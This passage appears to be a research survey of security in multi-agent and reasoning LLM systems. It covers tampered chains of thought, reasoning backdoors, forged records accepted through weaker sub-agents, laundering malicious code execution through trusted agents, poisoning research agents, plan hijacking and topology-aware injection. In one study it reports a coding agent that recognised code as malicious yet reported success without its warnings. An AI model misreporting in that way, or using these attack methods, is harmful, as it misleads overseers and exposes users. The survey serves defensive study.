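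The confound is serious for research on whether written reasoning drives a model's answers. Garcia repeated the procedure of a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues on new data and found that removing the answer line changed which part of the trace seemed most important. The confound matters less for security, because a model that copies a false conclusion has still adopted it.

Removing the conclusion from a trace before passing it on may be an easy defence to apply, but it can reduce accuracy. Without the answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on unaltered solutions fell from 61% to 27%.

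### Why altered steps matter more on hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) deleted everything after the altered step, so that no answer line was left over and the model had to continue from the error. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and counted how often it now reached a wrong answer, which they call error propagation. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the test on two others.

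| Task set | Gemma's normal accuracy | Error propagation, Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On the easy problems, Gemma nearly always ignored the altered step. It followed errors more often as the tasks got harder. Llama, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, followed them even more often. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because the DeepSeek model was also less accurate than Gemma but followed few errors on the harder sets. It has extra training in reasoning, which may have taught it to check its work.

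The comparison across task sets isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators in GSM8K but verbal claims in the other two. They therefore tested Gemma on some of the missing combinations. False verbal claims on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and false numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic did so in 64.5%, so difficulty still made a larger difference than the type of alteration.

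Human annotators checked a random sample and found a smaller gap in the same direction. They found error propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, where the automatic labels had given 44%. They also found it in 15% of MMLU cases and 0% of GSM8K cases.

The most effective verbal edit inserted a confident wrong answer, such as "The answer is clearly B", followed by an invented reason. It led to wrong answers in 36.8% of cases overall (31.0% on MMLU and 43.8% on BIG-Bench Hard). Contradicting a factual premise did so in only 8.5% of MMLU cases. However, a confident wrong answer resembles an answer line, so in some of the 36.8% of cases the model may have just copied it, as Garcia describes. The arithmetic problems are better evidence that models follow the written steps, because those edits changed the calculation partway through.

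In contrast to the results for Gemma and Llama, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that nine open reasoning models usually recovered from changes to their written reasoning. The researchers inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia into each model's own reasoning, then had the model continue from the altered version eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

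This conflicts with Jia and Mu's results less than it seems to, because the experimenters kept only problems that all nine models could already solve. Jia and Mu would expect little propagation on those problems. Recovery also lengthened the traces, which grew on average to more than three times their original length after the Wikipedia paragraph.

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model finish another's altered trace. QwQ-32B, a strong model, recovered in at least 97% of cases, whichever of three models had written the trace. A small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered in only 65% to 67%. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the model that finished the trace than on that of the model that began it, which is encouraging for systems that put a strong model downstream.

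In all these experiments, though, the model still has the question and can redo the work, whereas an orchestrator that receives a false account number can't recalculate it. Recovery rates on mathematics problems therefore probably overstate how well a model would cope with a false fact from outside, particularly when a sub-agent's summary has left out signs that the fact is false.

### Where in the trace an error does most damage

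Early errors do more harm than late ones when the model keeps reasoning after the error. In Jia and Mu's experiments, an altered step a quarter of the way through the trace led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, one halfway through in 27.4%, and one three-quarters of the way through in 22.5%. Early edits also did more harm in tests by von Recum and colleagues. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error. When one or two steps remained, 19.7% of errors propagated, compared with 41.0% when nine or more remained.

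Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report something that looks like the opposite. In their experiments, altered steps had the most effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. They changed a step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's preference for the correct answer at once. Let d be the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. The effect of the edit is then

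100 × (d_original − d_altered) / |d_original|

A value of 100 means that the preference has vanished, and a negative value means that it has grown.

The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that must answer immediately can't repair a late error or build on an early one. Deleting the later steps also makes a small effect hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, it could mean that the model doesn't rely on the altered step, or that the steps before it were already enough to reach the answer.

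Individual results also varied more widely than the range of 70% to 85%. On a logic task, the peak came anywhere from about 70% of the way through to the last step, depending on the model. On the same task, Gemma-2-9B had an average effect of −52.5 while answering 99% of the problems correctly, so damaging its reasoning made it surer of the right answer. The study covered only three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems per task, so it doesn't establish a general rule about the peak's position.

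### Whether models notice the edits

A model can recover from an error without recognising that someone has changed its trace. Von Recum and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the trace without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Its accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other kind of edit. Paraphrasing a trace can therefore reduce accuracy even if it introduces no errors.

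Spotting an odd step is different from detecting tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) directly asked four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) whether someone had modified their traces. The questions came from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and AIME 2025 (mathematics). Half the traces were intact, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

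The models were no better than chance at detecting edits to the trace when they weren't warned that someone might have changed it. With a warning they did modestly better, but the improvement was often too small to be statistically significant. This mostly held on GPQA and MMLU-Pro even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of the trace. The models detected changes to another model's trace about as well as changes to their own, so they don't seem to rely on knowing their own style.

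Napa and colleagues also told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy for an irrelevant inserted step ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen3, but accuracy for a deleted or paraphrased step was in the low single digits. In a separate detection test, they inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, and accuracy fell well below chance.

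None of the six main edits was a plain false statement, such as a wrong number, so these results concern tampering in general more than false claims. An informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, suggests that detection depends on an edit's content. According to Napa and colleagues, it found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits on mathematics problems but were more likely to detect edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions.

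Napa and colleagues expected closed frontier models to do best but couldn't test them, because the companies' interfaces don't let outsiders prefill the hidden reasoning. As an imperfect substitute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefilled the visible reply, which some closed models allow, with reasoning in a block marked as thinking. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted reasoning against the model's usual choice.

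When Wang and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it detected about 35% of the insertions and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy on altered and unaltered text averaged 67.6%. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions. Some closed models can therefore detect this kind of edit much better than the open models' results suggest, although this test used a visible block rather than hidden reasoning.

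The cues may also be superficial. In a test with longer transcripts, the testing software left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for suspicion, and removing them substantially changed the results.

How well a model detects replaced replies when asked is also a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue conversations that contained replaced replies, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted, and they seldom did. The unprompted rate is probably more relevant to working pipelines, where nobody is likely to ask.

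### Models trained to write corrupted reasoning

An attacker who can't edit a trace may be able to change the model that writes it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so routine testing can easily miss it. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors that target a model's reasoning.

Some of these backdoors make the model skip its reasoning and go straight to the attacker's answer. Others plant a flaw in the reasoning, so that the trace looks coherent but leads to a false conclusion. The survey includes an attack that makes code-writing models produce valid code with a hidden logical fault. The survey defines backdoors fairly broadly, including some attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged and instead poison the instructions or worked examples in the prompt.

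Detecting a model with altered weights is a different problem from detecting an edited trace. If the model skips its reasoning, a monitor has no trace to inspect. If it writes flawed reasoning, it writes the whole trace in its usual style, so there is no inserted passage to find. A reader would have to notice the flaw in the reasoning, and the experiments on hard tasks suggest that a downstream model may well follow the flawed reasoning instead.

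These attacks have practical limits. Changing the weights generally requires access to the data or process used for fine-tuning, and larger models take more computing power to change. Attackers also have to choose triggers that work reliably without attracting attention, and a planted rule may not work on unfamiliar inputs. The risk is therefore probably greater for a company that downloads a modified model from an unknown source than for one that uses the original developer's service. Hu and colleagues describe attacks on agents that poison the examples of multi-step work used in training, so that a trigger changes an intermediate decision or action. They conclude that monitoring an agent's final output isn't enough to ensure its safety.

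## Experiments on chains, where one agent reads another's report

In the payment example, the orchestrator depends on how carefully the sub-agent read the letter, unless it opens the letter itself. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) measured this dependence in two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Strong models that almost never accepted certain forged records as genuine when they read the files themselves often accepted them when a cheaper model did the reading.

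### Reading a forgery directly or through a sub-agent

The experiment used 180 short invented facts, so no model could know the answers from its training. In one, Kessa Lorn designed an agreement called the Velra compact, and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road. The question was who designed the compact. The genuine record was in a folder that an agent could search, and Wang and Mannby added forged documents supporting the wrong name.

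Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line that registered every genuine record in the archive. Some forgeries were notices amending the record, some were notes in which a senior archivist said that people had misread it, and some were sets of later sources repeating the false version. The most elaborate combined all three in five documents. The genuine record stayed in the folder, so a careful reader could still find the right answer. A trial counted as a failure only if the system answered correctly without the forgery and gave the forged answer with it.

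Wang and Mannby used the built-in sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex without modifying either product. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6-terra. Using a weaker model for this kind of work is tempting because it often costs a tenth as much per token. The table shows the number of failures in 180 trials, with a dash for combinations they didn't run.

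| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, repeated sources | 0 | – | 0 | – |
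| Codex, combined documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

The clearest results are the rises in failures from 1 to 75 in Claude Code and from 0 to 44 in Codex. Delegation alone doesn't explain them. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, failures stayed at 0 or 1, and when the folder contained no forgery, delegating to the weaker model produced no errors in either product. Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in a small agent program of their own, which failed in 553 of 900 trials with weaker sub-agents and 11 of 540 with equally strong ones. Some of the weaker sub-agents, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, were very weak by current standards.

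The paper's title slightly overstates its results. With the combined documents, Haiku 4.5 failed 136 times on its own, but the system containing it failed only 75 times, so the system was much safer than its weakest agent. With the archivist's note, Haiku alone failed on 22 facts and the system failed on 20, but only 5 facts were common to both. Testing the weak reader alone therefore gives a rough idea of how often the system will fail, but very little idea of which facts it will fail on.

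The instructions also differed between the two conditions. An orchestrator that read the files had to choose between two names, while a sub-agent usually had to summarise them. Wang and Mannby could give both agents the same instructions only in their own program, so the vaguer request to summarise may account for part of the effect in the commercial products.

### Forgeries that already fooled the orchestrator

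Wang and Mannby report only two failures in 1,080 trials of direct reading, but that total leaves out the forgeries that worked on the orchestrator without help from a sub-agent. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 trials and the combined documents in 99. Together, all tests of flawed forgeries, including those in the researchers' own program, produced 331 failures in 1,980 trials, or about 17%.

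When the researchers removed both flaws from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and GPT-5.6-sol accepted it every time. With the flaws removed, delegation made no difference. It's hard to call this carelessness, because a genuine correction would also have the right date and a proper accession line.

Delegation therefore adds risk when the sub-agent misses a forgery that the orchestrator would have caught. The letter with the out-of-date logo is probably an example. A letter from a more competent fraudster might fool both models.

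The forgeries that worked also varied by system. Repeating the false claim in several sources had no effect in Codex, but it caused the 553 failures in the researchers' own program. An explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed wherever the researchers tried it. The successful forgeries contained no instructions and looked like ordinary records.

### What the summary left out

Claude Code makes the sub-agent's report visible, so Wang and Mannby could check what reached the orchestrator. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it mentioned the missing provenance in all 180 trials, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in 96.

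The system failed in 21 of the 96 trials where the report included the warning (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't (64%). This suggests that losing the warning caused many of the failures, but the results for the archivist's note give little support for that explanation. Only 55 of those 180 reports mentioned the flaw, and the system failed in 7% of trials with the warning and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The sub-agents chose what to include, so neither comparison is a controlled test of the warning's effect.

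In the 21 failures, the orchestrator had the warning and gave the false answer anyway, although the same model failed only once in 180 trials when it saw the record itself. A missing accession line may seem less important when it is mentioned in the middle of another agent's summary.

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 made an average of 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the combined documents itself, and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this explanation a hypothesis because delegation also changes what the orchestrator sees. To separate the two effects, they would have to keep the delegation and either require or forbid one look at the original record, which they haven't done. Some of the drop is also unsurprising, since the sub-agent was now doing the searching. In Claude Code, the researchers had enforced delegation by removing the orchestrator's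 file tools, so it couldn't have opened the record even if it had been suspicious.

The hypothesis has some indirect support, since the attack didn't carry over to a code repository, where a single text search is enough to check a claim.

Summaries can lose important details even when nobody forges them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs between agents in which a summary drops part of a restriction or turns an order to stop into a caveat. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tracks how well rules that agents worked out for themselves survive a chain of handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss went away when each agent summarised the original record instead.

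### Repeating a fooled worker's conclusion

Wang and Mannby also tested a longer chain, this time in a simulation. An attacker tried to talk a worker into a wrong answer, the worker reported its conclusion, and a third model, the aggregator, answered from the report alone. The five aggregators, which included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. When the researchers also gave them the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker fooled the workers as often as before.

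The figure of 751 is less alarming than it sounds, because the design nearly guarantees it. The facts were invented and the report was the aggregator's only evidence, so even a perfect reasoner would have repeated the error. The six exceptions are harder to explain. The useful result is that all five models used the source correctly once they had it, although reading a short passage that states the answer is an easy test.

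Models adopted one fabricated report more often when it came as a sub-agent's tool result (102 of 120 trials) than when the identical text came as a message from a peer (18 of 39).

#### Suspicion worked as well as quotation

The grounded verifier is a defence that makes the sub-agent quote the original record. In a real agent product, it reduced failures from 15 in 40 trials to 3. A verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1. There were no failures when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. With 40 trials in each group, the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance, so the general warning worked as well as grounding here.

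This defence takes little effort, but the test was favourable to it because the forgeries contained flaws that a suspicious reader could find. The comparison also counted only the harm from forgeries, not how often a suspicious agent would reject a genuine correction. A payment agent that distrusted every change of bank details, for example, would leave some suppliers unpaid. In the simulation, a verifier that quoted the source protected all three models tested, while one that only stated the right answer protected two.

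#### How far the results reach

The researchers forced the orchestrator to delegate, mechanically in Claude Code and by instruction in Codex. In ordinary use it could sometimes open the file itself, and the experiment doesn't measure how often it would. The researchers also designed the forgeries so that only a careful reader would catch them, which is when a weak reader does the most damage.

In 3,652 pairs of repeated trials on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time. The difference between 20 failures and 22 is therefore too small to mean much, but the rise from 1 to 75 is far too large to be noise. The effect also appeared in small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Across the three, the orchestrator failed in none of 59 trials when reading directly and in 32 of 60 when delegating.

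### Laundering a request through a trusted agent

An attacker can also use the trust between agents to make a system take an action, not just accept a claim as in the experiments above. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted false error messages in files and web pages, stating that the content was available only after a further step. That step ran the attacker's program. The file-reading agent reported the problem, and the orchestrator asked a code-running agent to carry out the step in order to finish the user's task.

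Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Triedman and colleagues also call it laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent. Systems that adapt to errors are especially vulnerable, because following up on an error report is normally the right thing to do.

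Across three agent frameworks, a malicious web page led to the program running in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on how the framework organised its agents. Standard prompt injections almost never worked in the same systems. GPT-4o never complied when users openly asked it to run malicious code, but systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web attack trials. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the attack doesn't depend on models failing to recognise dangerous code. In some runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

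Triedman and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in one framework and found that a stronger orchestrator can make a system more vulnerable. With the same sub-agent model, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as orchestrator made the attack more successful in seven of eight comparisons, in one case raising its success rate from 30% to 68%. They suggest that a better orchestrator is better at completing a multi-step attack. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, by contrast, the orchestrator's skill helped it notice the forgery when it could see the evidence.

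#### Claims that pick up a citation on the way

Laundering also works on plain claims. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied systems in which several agents search the web and write a report with citations. One bad page can influence such a system even if it runs dozens of searches, because on many topics the searches keep returning the same few discussion threads, where anyone can post.

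The researchers intercepted search results instead of posting on real websites. They added one sentence to the search excerpt of a popular thread about food in Austin, recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. The final report described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the thread. After passing through the agents, one anonymous person's opinion looked like a research finding.

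The experiments tested three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all with GPT-4o-mini as the writing model. When an excerpt altered by adding about 13 words reached the system, the invented product or service appeared in 51%, 49% and 38% of reports respectively. In a harder test, the addition was a longer passage at the end of a full discussion thread, where it made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The rates were 53%, 41% and 30%.

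Since the systems used the same model, these differences come from their design. Co-STORM put every retrieved excerpt into its store of findings and cited the altered page every time. OmniThink kept only the passages closest to each section's topic, which excluded some of the false ones. An invented roadside-assistance company was also much easier to promote than an invented cryptocurrency, perhaps because models are more likely to treat unknown cryptocurrencies as suspect.

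Ignoring websites that anyone can edit would block this attack, but it would also remove real people's experiences, which are often why someone wants such a report. In a test with Co-STORM, ignoring these sites lowered an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the score is not very sensitive to where the information comes from.

A sub-agent's label may also affect how much an orchestrator trusts it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which the experimenters swapped two labels, so that a sub-agent from another developer appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator asked this sub-agent to install a software package and accepted its report of success without having it verified. The orchestrator did act on a false identity, but one run can't establish that the label caused this behavior.

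### Corrupting the plan

A false search result affects the steps that use it, but a false premise in the plan can affect every step. Altering one step of an n-step plan changes at most 1/n of it, whereas misleading the agent that writes the plan can change all of it at once.

In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) tested attacks on groups of three agents: a planner, an executor that carried out the plan and a critic that judged whether the work still served the user's goal. All three agents in a group used the same model. The attacks reached the planner as ordinary-looking tool results. They replaced its goal, changed its priorities, gave it false facts or redefined its role. The study covered nine models and 3,479 runs.

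The paper reports that more capable models are more vulnerable, citing GPT-5's attack success rate, which was the highest at 0.68. But an attack counted as successful when the critic said that the plan had drifted or was unsafe, so an attack that fooled the critic counted as a failure. GPT-5's high score could just as well mean that it was a good critic.

The study also measured how much the plans changed, a measure that doesn't depend on the critic. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's plans changed by 0.52 to 0.57, depending on the attack. Plans from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B changed by 0.45 to 0.77, although attacks on these models had success rates of almost zero. By this measure, GPT-5 wasn't unusually vulnerable.

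With GPT-4o and Llama, the plans changed substantially, but the critics nearly always approved them. Wang calls this a correlated blind spot because the planner and the critic share a model, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Plans for the same task can differ even without an attack, so Wang had two other models rate how well the approved plans matched the user's goal. Plans written without an attack scored 1.00, while the attacked plans scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, so the critics had approved some departures from the goal.

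The explanation is less certain than the finding. The paper says that neither judge shared a model with the systems under attack, but one judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which also ran one of those systems. Its ratings agreed closely with the other judge's. If they also agreed on plans written by Llama, then Llama could detect the problem as a judge even though it missed it as a critic. In that case, the critic's instructions or the material it had to read may have mattered as much as the shared model.

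Wang's proposed defence compares the plan with one written by a different model and flags it if the two differ too much. It flagged 71% to 89% of the attacks on GPT-4o and all of those on Llama. It also flagged every plan from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under two of the attacks, even though neither had changed the plans at all, so it would presumably have flagged them without an attack. A second model is a sensible check on a plan, but some of these detections may only reflect differences in how the two models plan.

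### Attacks that follow the group's topology

The agents that an attacker most wants to reach, such as those that can delete files, often have no contact with the outside world. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, first tested three multi-agent frameworks against two existing attacks that had succeeded against single agents in up to 77% of trials. Neither attack led to a harmful action. In the case they examined closely, a browsing agent accepted the false instruction, but the instruction never reached an agent that could carry it out.

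They then designed an attack around the topology. The attacker asks the system ordinary-looking questions to find out which agents it contains and who reports to whom. The reconstructed maps were fairly accurate, averaging 0.94 out of 1. The attacker then chooses a route from an exposed agent to a powerful one and words the message to look like normal work for each agent along the way.

To choose the route, Liang and colleagues gave each agent i a contamination level Tᵢ between 0 and 1. The influence on an agent at step t is the average level of the agents that write to it, raised to a power p greater than 1:

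Iᵢ(t) = (average of Tⱼ(t−1) over the agents j that write to i)ᵖ

The agent's own level then rises by that fraction of the distance left to 1:

Tᵢ(t) = Tᵢ(t−1) + (1 − Tᵢ(t−1)) Iᵢ(t)

Suppose p is 1.4, the value in their worked example. If an agent's only source is fully contaminated, its influence is 1. If the agent also has three clean sources, the average contamination is 0.25 and the influence falls to about 0.14. Clean senders therefore dilute the false message, whereas they have no effect in the model by Xie and colleagues. The equations ranked agents roughly in the right order but overestimated how much of the instruction survived, probably because agents reworded it along the way.

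The full attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of trials. For harmless but irrelevant instructions, the rates were 56% to 78% in stars and 42% to 66% in meshes. In the codeword experiment, the text reached nearly every agent in a full mesh. In the meshes here, not every agent had a link to every other, which may explain part of the difference. The goal was also harder, because a particular agent had to carry out an instruction at the end of a long route. When the attacker had no map and sent the message everywhere, harmful instructions usually succeeded less than 10% of the time.

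Liang and colleagues also attacked local copies of two popular applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. The three failures suggest useful design choices. In two, the false text ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the entry point carried mostly numbers, and formatting them into a table left little room for a persuasive sentence.

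### A pipeline of ten agents

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) conclude that attacks succeed because of a pipeline's architecture and that the choice of model makes little difference. This seems to contradict Wang and Mannby, who conclude that the outcome depends on the weakest reader.

Their pipeline had an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst and a coder, followed by a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a validator. In each run, all ten agents used the same model, which was GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. They based four attacks on failures they had found in recorded runs of agents.

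| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in retrieved content | The text travels at least two hops with no agent flagging it | 0.61–0.72 |
| False plans and fake approvals from reviewers | The orchestrator commits without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
| False signals that the task is finished | The agents comply with less than half of the plan | 0.81–0.86 |
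| Impostor agents | Later agents accept the impostor's text and forward it | 0.76–0.78 |

The pipeline rarely recovered after a successful attack, even though four of its agents were assigned some checking. The recovery rate for prompt injection and false completion signals was below 0.10 with every model. The highest rate for any attack was 0.22, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved against impostors. Injected instructions and false approvals travelled four to six hops, while false completion signals travelled fewer than two because they stopped the later agents from running.

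The paper has some problems with its numbers. It calls prompt injection the most effective attack, but prompt injection had the lowest success rates of the four. It may have been the most damaging, since the accuracy of the final answers fell furthest under it, but damage is different from success rate. The paper also reports 1,080 runs, but 20 tasks, three versions of each attack, four attacks and three models make 720. Both the 1,080 figure and the 90 runs without an attack would fit 30 tasks.

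Another inconsistency affects the main conclusion, that architecture matters about four times as much as the choice of model. Bappy and colleagues base this on success rates that they say differed by at most 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between attacks for any single model. However, the rates for prompt injection run from 0.61 to 0.72 across models, a difference of 0.11. And because no attack had a success rate above 0.86, the gap between attacks for the model with the 0.72 rate was at most 0.14.

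### Does the architecture matter more than the model?

The ten-agent experiment couldn't answer this question even if its numbers were correct, because Bappy and colleagues compared four attacks on one pipeline and never changed the architecture. The attacks also had different definitions of success, so some of the variation in their results may come from the scoring.

They support their conclusion with an equation that defines the probability of a successful attack as the probability that a message breaks some rule, such as the rule that retrieved data must not act as an instruction. The model doesn't appear in the equation because of this definition, but the probability can still depend on the model, since models write the messages and decide how to act on them.

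The two studies changed different things, so their results don't really conflict. Wang and Mannby put a weak reader below a strong orchestrator. Bappy and colleagues replaced all ten agents at once, always with a fairly capable model, so their pipeline never contained one agent much weaker than the rest. Some of their attacks were also hard for a careful reader to notice, since an impostor's report arrives from the expected place in the expected format.

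Wang and Mannby's own results also show a large effect of architecture. Giving the aggregators the source reduced their errors from about 96% to zero without changing any model. Together, the two studies suggest to me that the architecture determines which agent's reading of the evidence counts, and the model in that position determines how often the reading is wrong.

Experiments that vary the architecture find large effects, but in no consistent direction. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 arrangements of agents on harmful requests from a malicious user, a different threat from a corrupted report. On browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the requests. An orchestrator with two specialised agents completed 38%, probably because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking step. But when the orchestrator supervised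 one agent action by action, the rate fell to 3%. In trading systems with poisoned inputs, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) found that every multi-agent design was better than a single agent at resisting attacks that pushed towards buying.

In some of these comparisons, the model matters at least as much as the arrangement of agents. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that attacks on single browser agents succeeded 0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% with a Llama model. With a Qwen model, the success rate rose from 17% for a single agent to 36% in a star. Liang and colleagues found that the model affected their attack most, followed by the topology and then the framework. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested data theft in four arrangements. Most models were safer in some and less safe in others, with no consistent pattern, so a model's safety on its own was a poor guide to its safety in a group.

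Which model is weakest can also depend on the kind of evidence. In a simulated test of 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that those most resistant to a peer's unsupported claim tended to be the least resistant to a forged document. GPT-5.6-sol ignored the peer every time and followed the forged document every time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B followed the peer in 51% of trials and the document in 8%. Developers would need to test a model on the kind of evidence it will read before choosing it.

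A more direct test would start with a weak model as the researcher in the ten-agent pipeline, keep strong models in the other nine roles, and move the weak model from role to role. If failures rose only when the weak model was the sole reader of the evidence, that would support Wang and Mannby's account. If failures were equally common whichever role it held, that would be much better evidence for Bappy and colleagues' account.

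## Experiments on groups of agents that talk to one another

In a chain, each agent usually gets a claim once, from one predecessor. In a group whose members all write to one another, an agent can get the same claim several times, sometimes in messages based on its own. Suppose the company gives the timber supplier's invoice to three agents in a shared chat. The researcher reads the forged letter and posts the new account number. The bookkeeper copies the number into a draft ledger and posts the ledger. The approver compares the two messages and posts that the records match. To the researcher, the number now appears better supported than it did from the letter alone, even though all three agents are relying on that letter.

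Agents can also use the same links to correct one another. If the bookkeeper had a record of last year's payments, a single message from it might stop the transfer. Whether a group does better than a chain depends largely on whether some member has its own evidence, and the experiments differ considerably in this respect.

### One error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, who proposed the growth condition for false claims, also tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer. The researchers planted one error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error in every run.

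In a second test, they sent the team a false claim in a single message and checked whether it affected the final result. The message either stated the claim alone (bare) or presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix (framed). The table gives the results for the planted notice and the framed claims.

| Framework | Topology | Agents reached by the planted notice | Runs in which a framed claim reached the final result |
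|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 85–100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 77–100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 32–52% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98–100% |

Xie and colleagues planted the notice in the first agent's system instructions, where a developer tells an agent what its job is. An outside attacker normally can't write there, and the test was meant to measure spread, not to simulate an attack. An agent also has good reason to believe its developer about where the data is. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence of how gullible the agents were, but they do suggest that a reviewer isn't much help when it can't check the claim.

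How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the hub reached 100% of agents, while an error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The worker figures are oddly low, because in a team of four the worker with the error would make up 25% by itself. Either the count left that worker out, or the worker often didn't repeat the error, perhaps because the hub hadn't given it anything to do. In either case, a worker's error seldom got past the hub.

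Bare claims in the message test mostly failed. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where the claims reached the final result in 46.7% of runs. When framed, the same claims succeeded in most runs on every framework except CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, so topology can't explain why CrewAI did so much better. Xie and colleagues point to differences in how the two frameworks coordinate and route messages.

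Some of the framed messages were worded as cooperative instructions, so part of the framing's effect may be ordinary prompt injection rather than more believable claims. Xie and colleagues don't name the language model that the agents used, and a stronger one might have been harder to fool. Having each agent review its own message before sending it barely helped in the three frameworks where they tried this, and framed claims still reached the final result in 81% to 99% of runs.

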